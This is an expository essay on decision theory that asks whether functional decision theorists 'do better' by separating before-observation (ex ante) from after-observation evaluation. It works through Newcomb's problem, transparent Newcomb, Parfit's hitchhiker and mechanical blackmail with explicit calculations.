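# Before or after the observation: how to measure whether functional decision theorists do better

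## What does it mean to say that functional decision theorists do better?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will bring. Its two long-standing rivals are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Their main argument for it is that people who follow it end up with more of what they want. Most academic critics reply that they do not, or that they do so only in a sense that has no bearing on how to choose. The two sides agree on most of the arithmetic, so it is worth asking exactly what each side is adding up.

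### Acts, policies and expected utility

An agent in a decision problem chooses among several acts. Her act and the state of the world together determine the outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much she values it. Since she rarely knows the state, she evaluates each act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if she performs the act. Much of the disagreement to come is about how to interpret "if she performs the act".

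Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella when she leaves home. Getting soaked would lower her utility by 10 units, and carrying the umbrella would lower it by 3 whatever the weather. Before she looks out of the window, she gives rain a probability of one quarter, which is her prior. She also knows that the morning is cloudy on 90% of the days when rain follows and on 30% of the days that stay dry. She looks out and sees cloud. Of every 1,000 mornings, 225 are cloudy and followed by rain, and 225 are cloudy but stay dry, so the probability of rain is now one half. This replacement of the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed is called updating. She now expects to lose 5 units of utility by going without the umbrella and 3 by taking it, so she takes it. If the sky had been clear, the probability of rain would have dropped below 5%, and she would have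 left the umbrella at home.

She could also have chosen a policy before looking at the sky. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and with two skies and two acts she has four of them. Using only her prior probabilities, she would calculate an expected cost of 1.6 for "take it if cloudy, leave it if clear", 2.5 for never carrying the umbrella, 3 for always carrying it, and 3.9 for carrying it only under a clear sky. For each sky, the best policy assigns the same act she would have chosen after seeing it. The two calculations normally agree like this, and when they do, nobody needs to ask which one is basic.

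### Newcomb's problem and the theories that divide over it

Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into the literature in 1969, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the following version. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box. She then leaves. Her past predictions in such cases were right 99% of the time. Dollars stand for units of utility throughout.

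| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Outcomes depend on options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the theory as taking that dependence to be causal "rather than merely evidential". Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule in a notation they borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

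CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and x is what she has observed. A is the set of acts open to her, and a is any act in that set. V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expectation, and the vertical bar means "given". The term OBS = x shows that she has updated on her observation. The term do(ACT = a) means that she imagines setting her act to a, changing whatever that act causes, and leaving everything else as it was. "Argmax" picks out the act with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the act to the contents of box B, so the probability that the box is full stays at some value p whichever act she imagines. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both boxes.

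An evidential decision theorist chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. Her formula, E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a ), has no "do", so she in effect treats her own act as evidence. If she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, which gives an expected $990,000. If she two-boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which gives an expected $11,000. So she one-boxes. With these payoffs, she would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 50.05%. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, for example, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time and still get $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

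EDT also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer. An agent who follows CDT smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this case early in their paper but later call it "badly confused", partly because there is a known defense of EDT. An agent who already feels the craving has that evidence of the lesion, so she learns nothing more from smoking. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example, and they make the same objection to EDT with a blackmail case instead.

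A functional decision theorist chooses the output of her decision function that would give the best outcome wherever that function is computed or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to picture two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Both show 7336, though neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they hold that a competent predictor stands to the agent roughly as one calculator stands to the other. Their rule reads:

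FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )

The symbols mean the same as before, except that the arrows in G now represent logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation. The expression in quotation marks (underlined in the original) is the name of a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for "whatever FDT outputs, given these inputs", and the agent sets it directly to a. In Newcomb's problem, both her act and the prediction depend on that variable. If she sets it to one-boxing, the box in her model is 99% likely to be full. She therefore gets the same expected values as the evidential theorist, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In the smoking lesion problem, the cancer does not depend on the variable, so she smokes.

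The causal formula contains the term OBS = x and the functional formula does not, so a functional agent does not update on her observation before weighing her options. She uses the observation only as an input to her decision function. Having seen x, she chooses what the function will output on x, and she scores that choice with probabilities that still leave open whether she would see x at all. This feature is hard to notice in ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the agent there sees nothing informative before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent selects a whole policy and then looks up her act in it. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to derive the logical arrows in G from observation and experiment, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. This is a serious gap, but in most of the standard stories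 both sides agree on what the predictor would have forecast, so they can argue about utility without a general account of how to derive the arrows.

The refusal to update is older than the name FDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagined an agent as a program that receives an input and returns an output. The program considers all the possible worlds it cares about, finds where each one calls it with that input, and returns the output that makes those worlds go best overall. It never eliminates the worlds its input rules out and rescales the rest, although it may ignore worlds its output cannot affect. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, and the name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes a later version of UDT,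 in which the agent uses its prior to score every policy, meaning every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, before any input arrives. The agent then applies the best policy to whatever input it receives.

### The claim that FDT agents get more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their abstract that functional decision theorists "achieve more utility than CDT on Newcomb's problem", more than EDT on the smoking lesion, and more than both in a problem where a driver can tell whether a stranded hitchhiker will pay for a rescue. They also argue, among other things, that an FDT agent doesn't need to bind herself in advance (precommitment) and never expects to lose by learning something. But they say that these other arguments depend on the one about utility. "Utility has primacy," they write, and FDT's success by that measure is their reason for believing in the theory.

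They say that followers of all three theories would be delighted to learn that "a beloved daughter adheres to FDT", because she will get more of what she wants out of life. It would then be strange if some other theory were the correct account of rationality, since loving parents would have reason to keep their children from learning it, knowing they would do worse if they believed it.

The argument is old. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, recalls that evidential theorists have taunted causal ones with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene thinks the taunt fails to vindicate EDT because the success of evidential agents in Newcomb problems does not generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT's success does. The traditional causalist answer, which they attribute to the philosopher James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality,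 and that a rational person can regret the arrangement without wishing she had chosen otherwise. That answer has some force against a theory that also loses elsewhere, as EDT seems to, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that using it against FDT assumes the point in dispute, that one-boxing is irrational.

### What "more utility" could mean

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) collects the ways Yudkowsky and Soares's paper states its main criterion. He says he agrees with something like the spirit of judging by utility achieved, but he complains that they use the phrase for several different quantities.

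The most common reading is that FDT agents get more of what they want over their whole lives, and so the daughter fares better. On this reading, we are assessing a way of making decisions that someone uses in every situation she faces. But when Yudkowsky and Soares first compare the theories, they define "utility achieved" as what an agent would get on average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. In Newcomb's problem, that measure clearly favours one-boxers. A hundred of them would expect to collect $99 million between them, while a hundred two-boxers would expect $1.1 million.

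In other passages, the paper claims that FDT agents get more utility in expectation. One of these passages discusses a variant of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. MacAskill points out that the paper does not define the point at which the agents in this variant stand to gain more, or which notion of expected utility applies. The omission matters even in the ordinary problem, because a causal theorist will say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, by exactly $1,000, and she is right on her way of computing expectations. Saying that FDT wins "in expectation" therefore already takes a side, unless one also says whose expectation it is and what is taken as given.

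Yudkowsky and Soares also write that they prefer to judge theories by the utility the theories tend to achieve in practice. Taken literally, that would require a record of how people who follow each theory have fared, but the paper supplies worked dilemmas instead. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which, roughly, only the agent's behaviour affects what she gets. They have no formal definition of fair problems.

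The last item on the list is the oddest. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona, their model FDT agent, picks the act from the best scenario she imagines, even if this means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". Some of the utility that counts in favor of her choice is in worlds where she would have seen something else. MacAskill does not find this measure compelling, and notes that CDT and EDT could both do well by it if one were free to choose the worlds.

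Abram Demski, a defender of the updateless approach who had commented on MacAskill's draft, proposed replacing the six readings with one, on which an agent does well if her policy has the highest expected utility by the prior for the problem at hand. MacAskill answered that this criterion appears nowhere in the paper and gives silly results. Suppose that your prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that, by the prior, you should still order avocado. Demski replied that the prior is used to score policies, and that the policy "order whichever you turn out to like" scores higher by the prior than "order avocado regardless". Demski is right, because, as in the umbrella case, a plan that responds to evidence scores better beforehand than one that ignores it. The reply gives the claim a definite meaning for UDT, and for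 FDT so far as it chooses the same acts, but it does not show that we should judge agents by the prior.

### Before the observation and after it

MacAskill says that which theory a parent should hope his daughter follows depends on what the world is like. In a country that burned functional decision theorists at the stake, nobody would want their child to follow FDT. In his second example, long-dead predictors have left opaque boxes for the daughter to choose from. If the parent doesn't know what is in them, he should hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If he has found out and she has not, he should hope that she follows CDT. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A parent who hasn't looked in the boxes can expect a one-boxing daughter to get $990,000 and a two-boxing daughter to get $11,000. A parent who has looked and seen the million knows that a one-boxing daughter will get $1,000,000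 and a two-boxing daughter $1,001,000. Which theory does better therefore depends on what the parent knows, even when the daughter, the boxes and the theories are the same.

Economists have names for the stages at which one can make such an evaluation. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ partly in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare. There are usually three stages, which Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) define for games in which each player has some private information. At the ex ante stage, no player knows even her own information. At the interim stage, she knows only her own and computes expected utility conditional on it. At the ex post stage, everyone's information is known and no uncertainty remains. For the woman with the umbrella, ex ante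 is before she looks at the sky, interim is after she has looked, and ex post is the evening, when she knows whether it rained.

Two of these are mostly enough for the debate over FDT. From the ex ante standpoint, we judge policies by their expected utility under the probabilities held before the observation. Cooper and colleagues describe this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, time before she faced the problem. An act is policy-optimal if the best policy from that standpoint prescribes it. From the after-observation standpoint, we judge acts by their expected utility given what the agent has observed. Economists would call this standpoint interim, but people arguing about FDT often call it "ex post". That does little harm when the observation removes all uncertainty, as it does for someone looking into two transparent boxes, because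 the interim and ex post stages are then the same, but it is misleading when the agent is still uncertain about something.

Separating the two standpoints clarifies several of the meanings on MacAskill's list. An average over repeated trials is an ex ante measure, because it includes both the runs where the predictor filled the box and those where she left it empty. Lifetime utility, calculated before the life begins, is also ex ante. An average over only the runs that open with a particular observation would be a different number, and could rank the agents differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, had already made a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), writing that whether FDT agents do better "depends on how success is measured". CDT often does better if we look at an agent already inside a given problem, but FDT often does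 better if we also count which problems her way of deciding tends to put her in.

Eight years later, in July 2026, the forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as being at an impasse, with both sides unwilling to give up deeply held intuitions. Each side can also point to a calculation that favours it. So when Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agents get more utility, one has to ask whether that utility is calculated from before or after the agent's observation.

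## Why can the best plan beforehand differ from the best act afterwards?

In the umbrella example, planning before looking at the sky and deciding after looking led to the same acts, but in some problems with predictors the two lead to different acts. To see why, we can write the value of a policy as a sum, with one term for each thing the agent might observe.

### When the two calculations must agree

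Let π stand for a policy, o for an observation, and π(o) for the act that the policy assigns to that observation. From the ex ante standpoint, the value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × E[ U | o, π ]

where the sum runs over all the possible observations. P(o | π) is the probability that an agent with policy π will observe o, and E[ U | o, π ] is the utility she can expect if she does.

In an everyday problem this sum is simpler than it looks. Her policy doesn't affect what she will observe, since 45% of mornings are cloudy whatever she plans to do about clouds. Nor does her plan for one observation affect how she fares after another, since a decision to leave the umbrella at home on clear days makes no cloudy day wetter. When both of these things are true, we can call the problem separable, and the value of the policy becomes

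V(π) = Σ P(o) × E[ U | o, π(o) ]

Each planned act now appears in only one term, multiplied by a probability that the agent cannot change. She therefore gets the largest total by picking, for each observation, the act with the highest expected utility given that observation. She would choose the same way if she waited until after the observation. Conversely, any best policy must assign such an act to every observation that has some chance of occurring. If a policy assigned an inferior act to one of them, she could switch to the better act and raise that term without changing the others.

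The umbrella case is an example. Cloudy mornings contribute 1.35 to the expected cost if she plans to take the umbrella on them, and 2.25 if she plans to leave it. Clear mornings contribute 1.65 if she takes it and 0.25 if she leaves it. Each of the four policies has an expected cost that adds one number from each pair (1.6, 2.5, 3 or 3.9), so the lowest is the sum of the smaller number from each pair.

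Economists routinely teach that choosing the best act for each signal separately gives the same answer as choosing the whole decision rule at once. Holmstrom (2003) presents both methods in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, lecture notes for a course at MIT. In his notation, an act a in a state of nature θ has utility u(a, θ), and a signal y occurs together with that state with probability p(y, θ). Neither expression includes the decision rule, so the notation cannot represent a signal that becomes more likely because of how the agent would respond to it, or a payoff that depends on how she would have responded to some other signal. It is safe to assume that neither occurs in his examples, a sales forecast and a medical test. Whether a patient has a disease, for instance, does not depend on what she would do about the test result.

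### The sandwiches again

MacAskill's sandwich objection fails because it concerns a separable problem. Suppose that before tasting anything, you think it 70% likely that you will prefer avocado and 30% likely that you will prefer hummus. The sandwich you prefer is worth 10 to you and the other is worth 4. By the prior, always ordering avocado is worth 8.2 and always ordering hummus is worth 5.8, but both policies ignore the tasting. Demski's policy, "order whichever you turn out to like", is worth 10.

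In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill also took FDT, as the FDT paper presents it, to recommend the avocado even to someone who has found that she prefers hummus. But the paper's formula gives hummus as the better choice. An agent who has found that she likes hummus sets the output of her decision function for that input only. What she would have eaten if she had liked avocado adds the same amount to both options, so it cancels out, leaving her to compare 0.3 × 10 for hummus with 0.3 × 4 for avocado. Demski remarked that judging by the prior is equivalent to updating in this case but not in every case, and gave transparent Newcomb as one exception.

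### Two ways in which a problem can fail to be separable

Sometimes what the agent would do after an observation affects how likely she is to make that observation. Blackmail can work like this, if blackmailers avoid people they expect to refuse to pay. In other problems the chances are fixed, but what she would do after one observation affects what she receives after a different one. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, when a coin lands one way, a stranger pays people according to what they would have done if it had landed the other way.

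A small change to the umbrella problem shows how the second kind of failure works. Suppose the woman's employer dislikes umbrellas and can perfectly predict what his employees would do. On every clear morning, he pays a bonus worth 2 units to each employee who would have left her umbrella at home if the sky had been cloudy. He pays no bonus on cloudy mornings, and the weather is as before. If she sees cloud, she still expects to lose 3 units by taking the umbrella and 5 by leaving it, so she does better to take it. Before she looks, however, the policy of never carrying an umbrella now earns her the bonus on 55% of mornings. This cuts the policy's expected loss from 2.5 units to 1.4, while "take it if cloudy, leave it if clear" still has an expected loss of 1.6. The best plan is therefore to leave the umbrella at home under a cloudy sky, even though taking it is the better act once she sees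 cloud.

Both of her calculations are correct. The bonus comes on clear mornings, and once she has seen cloud, she gives a clear morning a probability of zero.

### Transparent Newcomb

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is the best-known problem in which a planned response changes the chance of the observation. Greene traces it to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in whose version the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares credit their version to Gary Drescher. In their version, the predictor puts $1 million in box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time.

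It matters that the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a full box, and not simply what the agent will end up doing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why forecasting the act itself can fail. An agent might have a policy of taking one box if B is empty and both if B is full. If the predictor expects her to take one box and fills B, she takes both. If the predictor expects her to take both and leaves B empty, she takes one. No forecast of her act can be right, so the predictor cannot be reliable for this agent. The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with this by banning such policies. The ban is unnecessary if the predictor forecasts the response to a full box, because every policy assigns some act to a full box, and that act can be forecast correctly.

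With two observations and two acts, the agent has four policies.

| Act if B is full | Act if B is empty | Chance that B is full | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | 99% | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 1% | $10,010 |

The policy in the top row gives the agent $1,000,000 with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01, the predictor wrongly leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. The policy's expected value is therefore $990,010. An agent who always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, for an expected value of $11,000.

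Now suppose the agent has looked. If B is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If B is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. In either case, she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

We can see where the difference comes from by changing only the best policy's response to a full box, from taking one box to taking both. The agent then collects an extra $1,000 whenever B is full, but B is now full only 1% of the time, so this adds $10 to her expected winnings beforehand. The chance of a full box falls by 98 percentage points, which costs her $980,000 in expectation. The chance of an empty box rises by the same amount, and she gets $1,000 when B is empty, so she recovers $980. Altogether, the change lowers her expected winnings by $979,010. For an agent who already sees a full box, the probability of a full box is 1 whichever act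 she considers, so her calculation includes the extra $1,000 but not the $980,000 loss.

Nobody forecasts what she plans to do about an empty box, so that plan changes neither the chance of seeing an empty box nor what she gets from a full one. She should therefore take both boxes if she sees an empty one, whether we judge the choice before or after she looks. This qualifies a remark in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where Schwarz wrote that a person who sees nothing in the right-hand box also fares better by following CDT. Schwarz's demon simply forecasts whether people take one box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a functional decision theorist who finds the box empty gets the $1,000 just as a causal decision theorist does, and the two act differently only when the box is full.

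Suppose a thousand people take one box whatever they see, and another thousand always take both. On average, 990 of the one-boxers find a full box and 10 find an empty one. For the two-boxers, these numbers are swapped. Whether the box is full or empty, a two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer who finds the same thing. Yet the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A group can be ahead in every subgroup and behind overall if most of its members are in the subgroup where everybody does badly. Both sides of the debate over FDT can therefore cite true figures about the same two thousand people. They disagree about whether an agent who knows which subgroup she is in should still care how people like her are distributed between the subgroups.

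### How accurate the predictor has to be

An accuracy of 99% is much more than the ex ante argument needs. Write r for the probability that the forecast is right. Taking one box when B is full and both when it is empty is then worth

1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r)

and always taking both is worth

1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r

The two expected payoffs are equal when 1,999,000r = 1,000,000, or r is about 0.50025, so the predictor only has to be very slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The threshold is a little lower than the 0.5005 for opaque boxes because an agent who sees that B is empty can take the $1,000.

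If the predictor's accuracy is exactly 0.5, B is full half the time whatever the agent's policy is. The problem is then separable, and taking both boxes is both the best plan and the best act. Between 0.5 and 0.50025, the agent's policy affects the chance that B is full, but not by enough to make up for the $1,000 lost by taking only B. So when separability fails, the standpoints can disagree, but they don't have to. Someone who has already seen the contents gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whether the predictor errs half the time or once in a million.

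### The calculation in the FDT paper

The paper misprints a formula behind these figures. Fiona, the model FDT agent, may be uncertain about what she would do if B were empty, and q is her probability that she would take both boxes. The paper correctly values one-boxing on a full box at $990,000 + 0.01q × $1,000, but it prints the value of two-boxing as "$110,00 + q · $990", where the first figure should be $10,010. If q is 1, as it should be, the totals are the $990,010 and $11,000 in the table. The misprint doesn't affect the argument, because one-boxing is far ahead for every value of q.

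The other slip is in the formula that the paper displays for Fiona's expected utility, which includes the term OBS = full, as the formulas for CDT and EDT do. The calculation beneath it omits that term. If the calculation included it, B would be full in every scenario Fiona considered, she would be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and she would take both boxes. Instead she includes the 1% chance that B is empty if she one-boxes and the 99% chance that it is empty if she two-boxes, so she one-boxes. The general statement of FDT earlier in the paper also has no such term, so the mistake is in the displayed formula.

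### Which part of FDT does the work

FDT's formula differs from the causal one in two respects: the agent sets the output of her decision function instead of her act, and she doesn't update. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences, which are easy to confuse because both seem to be involved whenever she one-boxes. They start from three ways of connecting a choice with its outcomes: evidential, causal, and functional (which also counts logical dependence through a shared function). An agent can combine each of these with updating or not updating, which makes six theories.

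They try out all six on ordinary Newcomb, on transparent Newcomb, and on a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In the twin case, the agent faces an opponent with the same source code, and each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither observes the other's choice before making her own. MacDermott and colleagues get these results:

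| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, agents who update on what they see take both boxes, and the rest take one, whether their theory is evidential, causal or functional. With the twins there is nothing to update on, and only causal theorists defect. Someone could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about calculators and shared functions and still take both transparent boxes, if she updates on what she sees. She could also reject all of it and take one box by not updating, as the causal theorist in the fifth row does.

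That row depends on an assumption about the predictor. A causal theorist who chooses among policies will favour one-boxing if having that policy causes the predictor to fill the box, which is how MacDermott and colleagues describe the case. Cooper and colleagues point out that the predictor could instead have based her forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Nothing the agent resolved to do later would then cause the box to be full, and a causal theorist judging from any later moment would still recommend two-boxing. They therefore use an evidential notion of the best policy, on which P(o | π) is the probability of the observation given that the agent has the policy, whatever the reason for the connection. The 99% and 1% in the table of policies are evidential probabilities in this sense. A strict causalist can accept them as reasons for adopting a policy only when the policy comes before the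 forecast and causes it.

Choosing whole policies is not enough by itself either. An agent might see that box B is full, update on this, and then compare policies rather than acts. Policies of taking only box B when it is full would then be worth $1,000,000 to her, and policies of taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000, so she would take both. MacDermott and colleagues add that it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who has already updated would act differently if she chose a policy rather than an act. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

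### Why EDT changes its answer when the box is opened

The clearest evidence that not updating is what matters here comes from evidential decision theory (EDT). An evidential theorist takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem but takes both when she can see the money. Once she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, and she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000.

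People who one-box on instinct often aren't reasoning as EDT does. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the problem to undergraduates and finding that few of his one-boxers reasoned that way. After some discussion, many agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both were transparent. They had been thinking that a commitment to one-boxing would make it likely that the million would be there. That is an argument about plans, and it applies whether or not anyone can see into the box.

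An evidential theorist therefore has reason not to look inside box B. If it stays opaque, she expects $990,000. If she will see inside before choosing, she will take both boxes whatever she finds. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, so she expects only $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold, and with these numbers she would pay up to $979,000.

I. J. Good published a famous proof in 1967 that free information can never make a rational agent expect to do worse, which seems to rule this out, but the proof rests on assumptions that can fail. Good reasoned that an agent who chooses without the information has to pick one act for every possible answer. If she learns the answer first, she can pick the best act for each, and on average this can't be worse than the best single act. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows that the proof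 depends, among other things, on each answer having the same probability whichever way the agent chooses. In a case he calls Newcomb Revelation, an agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has allowed for her response to this offer. An evidential theorist will think the box very probably full if she one-boxes without looking, and very probably empty if she looks. Suppose she is convinced that she will decline to look and will one-box. If she now applies Good's formula using her present confidence that the box is full, it gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000, which Schwarz calls "clearly wrong". Good's proof fails here for much the same reason that Holmstrom's result fails in transparent Newcomb, since both weight the possible observations by probabilities that are assumed to stay the same whatever the agent is going to do.

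Making box B transparent thus affects each kind of agent's expected winnings differently, when these are calculated beforehand with a 99% accurate predictor. A causal decision theorist expects $11,000 either way, because she always takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist's expected winnings drop from $990,000 to $11,000. A functional decision theorist expects $10 more, because on the rare occasions when the predictor has wrongly left the box empty, she can see this and take the $1,000.

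## How do counterfactual mugging, blackmail and the desert rescue come out from each standpoint?

In transparent Newcomb, what an agent plans to do if she sees a full box affects her chance of seeing one. Separability fails in the same way when a driver decides whether to rescue her from the desert, and when a blackmailer decides whether to threaten her. It fails in the other way in counterfactual mugging. The cases also differ in how much the person who has to carry out the best plan loses by doing so.

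### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares take this case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a ride to the city, on the condition that she withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

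Once the agent is in the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her no further benefit, so an agent who follows CDT keeps the money. An agent who follows EDT keeps it too, since she already knows that she is safe, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

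To compare the policies beforehand, we can treat the 99% as the driver's chance of being right about what the agent would do in the city. An agent who would pay is rescued with probability 0.99 and then loses $1,000. With probability 0.01 the driver wrongly disbelieves her, and she loses $1,000,000. Her policy is worth

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

An agent who would keep the money gets a free ride with probability 0.01 and dies with probability 0.99, so her policy is worth −$990,000.

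The gap between the two policies is $979,010, the same amount that an agent gave up in transparent Newcomb by planning to take both boxes when B was full. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and subtracting $1,001,000 from the agent's payoff in each outcome of transparent Newcomb does give the hitchhiker's payoffs. Leaving the $1,000 in its box corresponds to paying the driver, and finding box B empty and taking the $1,000 corresponds to dying in the desert. The driver, like the predictor, only has to be right slightly more than half the time for paying to be the better policy.

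Many people nevertheless say that they would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, because death in the desert is vivid and cheating one's rescuer seems like a betrayal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, suggests removing the sense of betrayal by replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious AI system. It demands that the agent burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Carlsmith is happy to pay in the original case, though he allows that gratitude and promise-keeping may complicate that case.

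The equivalence is a good argument for treating the two problems alike, but we could do that by changing either answer. Someone who pays the driver out of gratitude may decide that burning $1,000 is pointless once the driver is a machine that no longer exists. The payer has at least benefited from her policy, since she is alive in the city when the time comes to pay.

### Mechanical blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI system that grew rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and writes a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the system can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

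Yudkowsky and Soares use smaller sums in their version, mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and a computer program that will publish it if run. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the blackmailer cannot stop it, but it will stop if the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Running the program also sends the agent a letter, and she runs it if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

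An agent holding the letter loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. Agents who follow CDT or EDT therefore pay, and the blackmailer knows she can safely threaten them. If her predictions are perfect, an agent who would refuse never gets a letter and loses nothing.

Now let the blackmailer make mistakes. Write ε for the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and assume that she always recognises people who would pay. An agent with the policy of paying is certain to get the letter and loses $1,000. An agent with the policy of refusing gets it with probability ε and then loses $1,000,000, so her expected loss is ε × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy when

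ε × $1,000,000 < $1,000

that is, when ε is below 0.001, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% chance of error, for which the expected loss from refusing is $900. Fiona therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand, and even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%". This appears to be a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011% a refuser would expect to lose only $110, and Fiona would still refuse, whereas at 0.11% she would expect to lose $1,100.

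With an error rate of 0.09%, 100,000 people who would pay lose $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. Among 100,000 people who would refuse, 90 receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $90 million in total. Refusers lose $100 less on average, but each of the 90 could have saved $999,000 by paying.

This case therefore requires a far more accurate predictor than transparent Newcomb does. A Newcomb agent who follows the best plan gives up $1,000 when she finds a full box, but her plan makes the $1,000,000 much more likely. A refuser who receives a letter gives up $999,000, and the rest of the time her plan saves her only the $1,000 she would otherwise have paid. Refusing is the better plan only if refusers almost never receive a letter.

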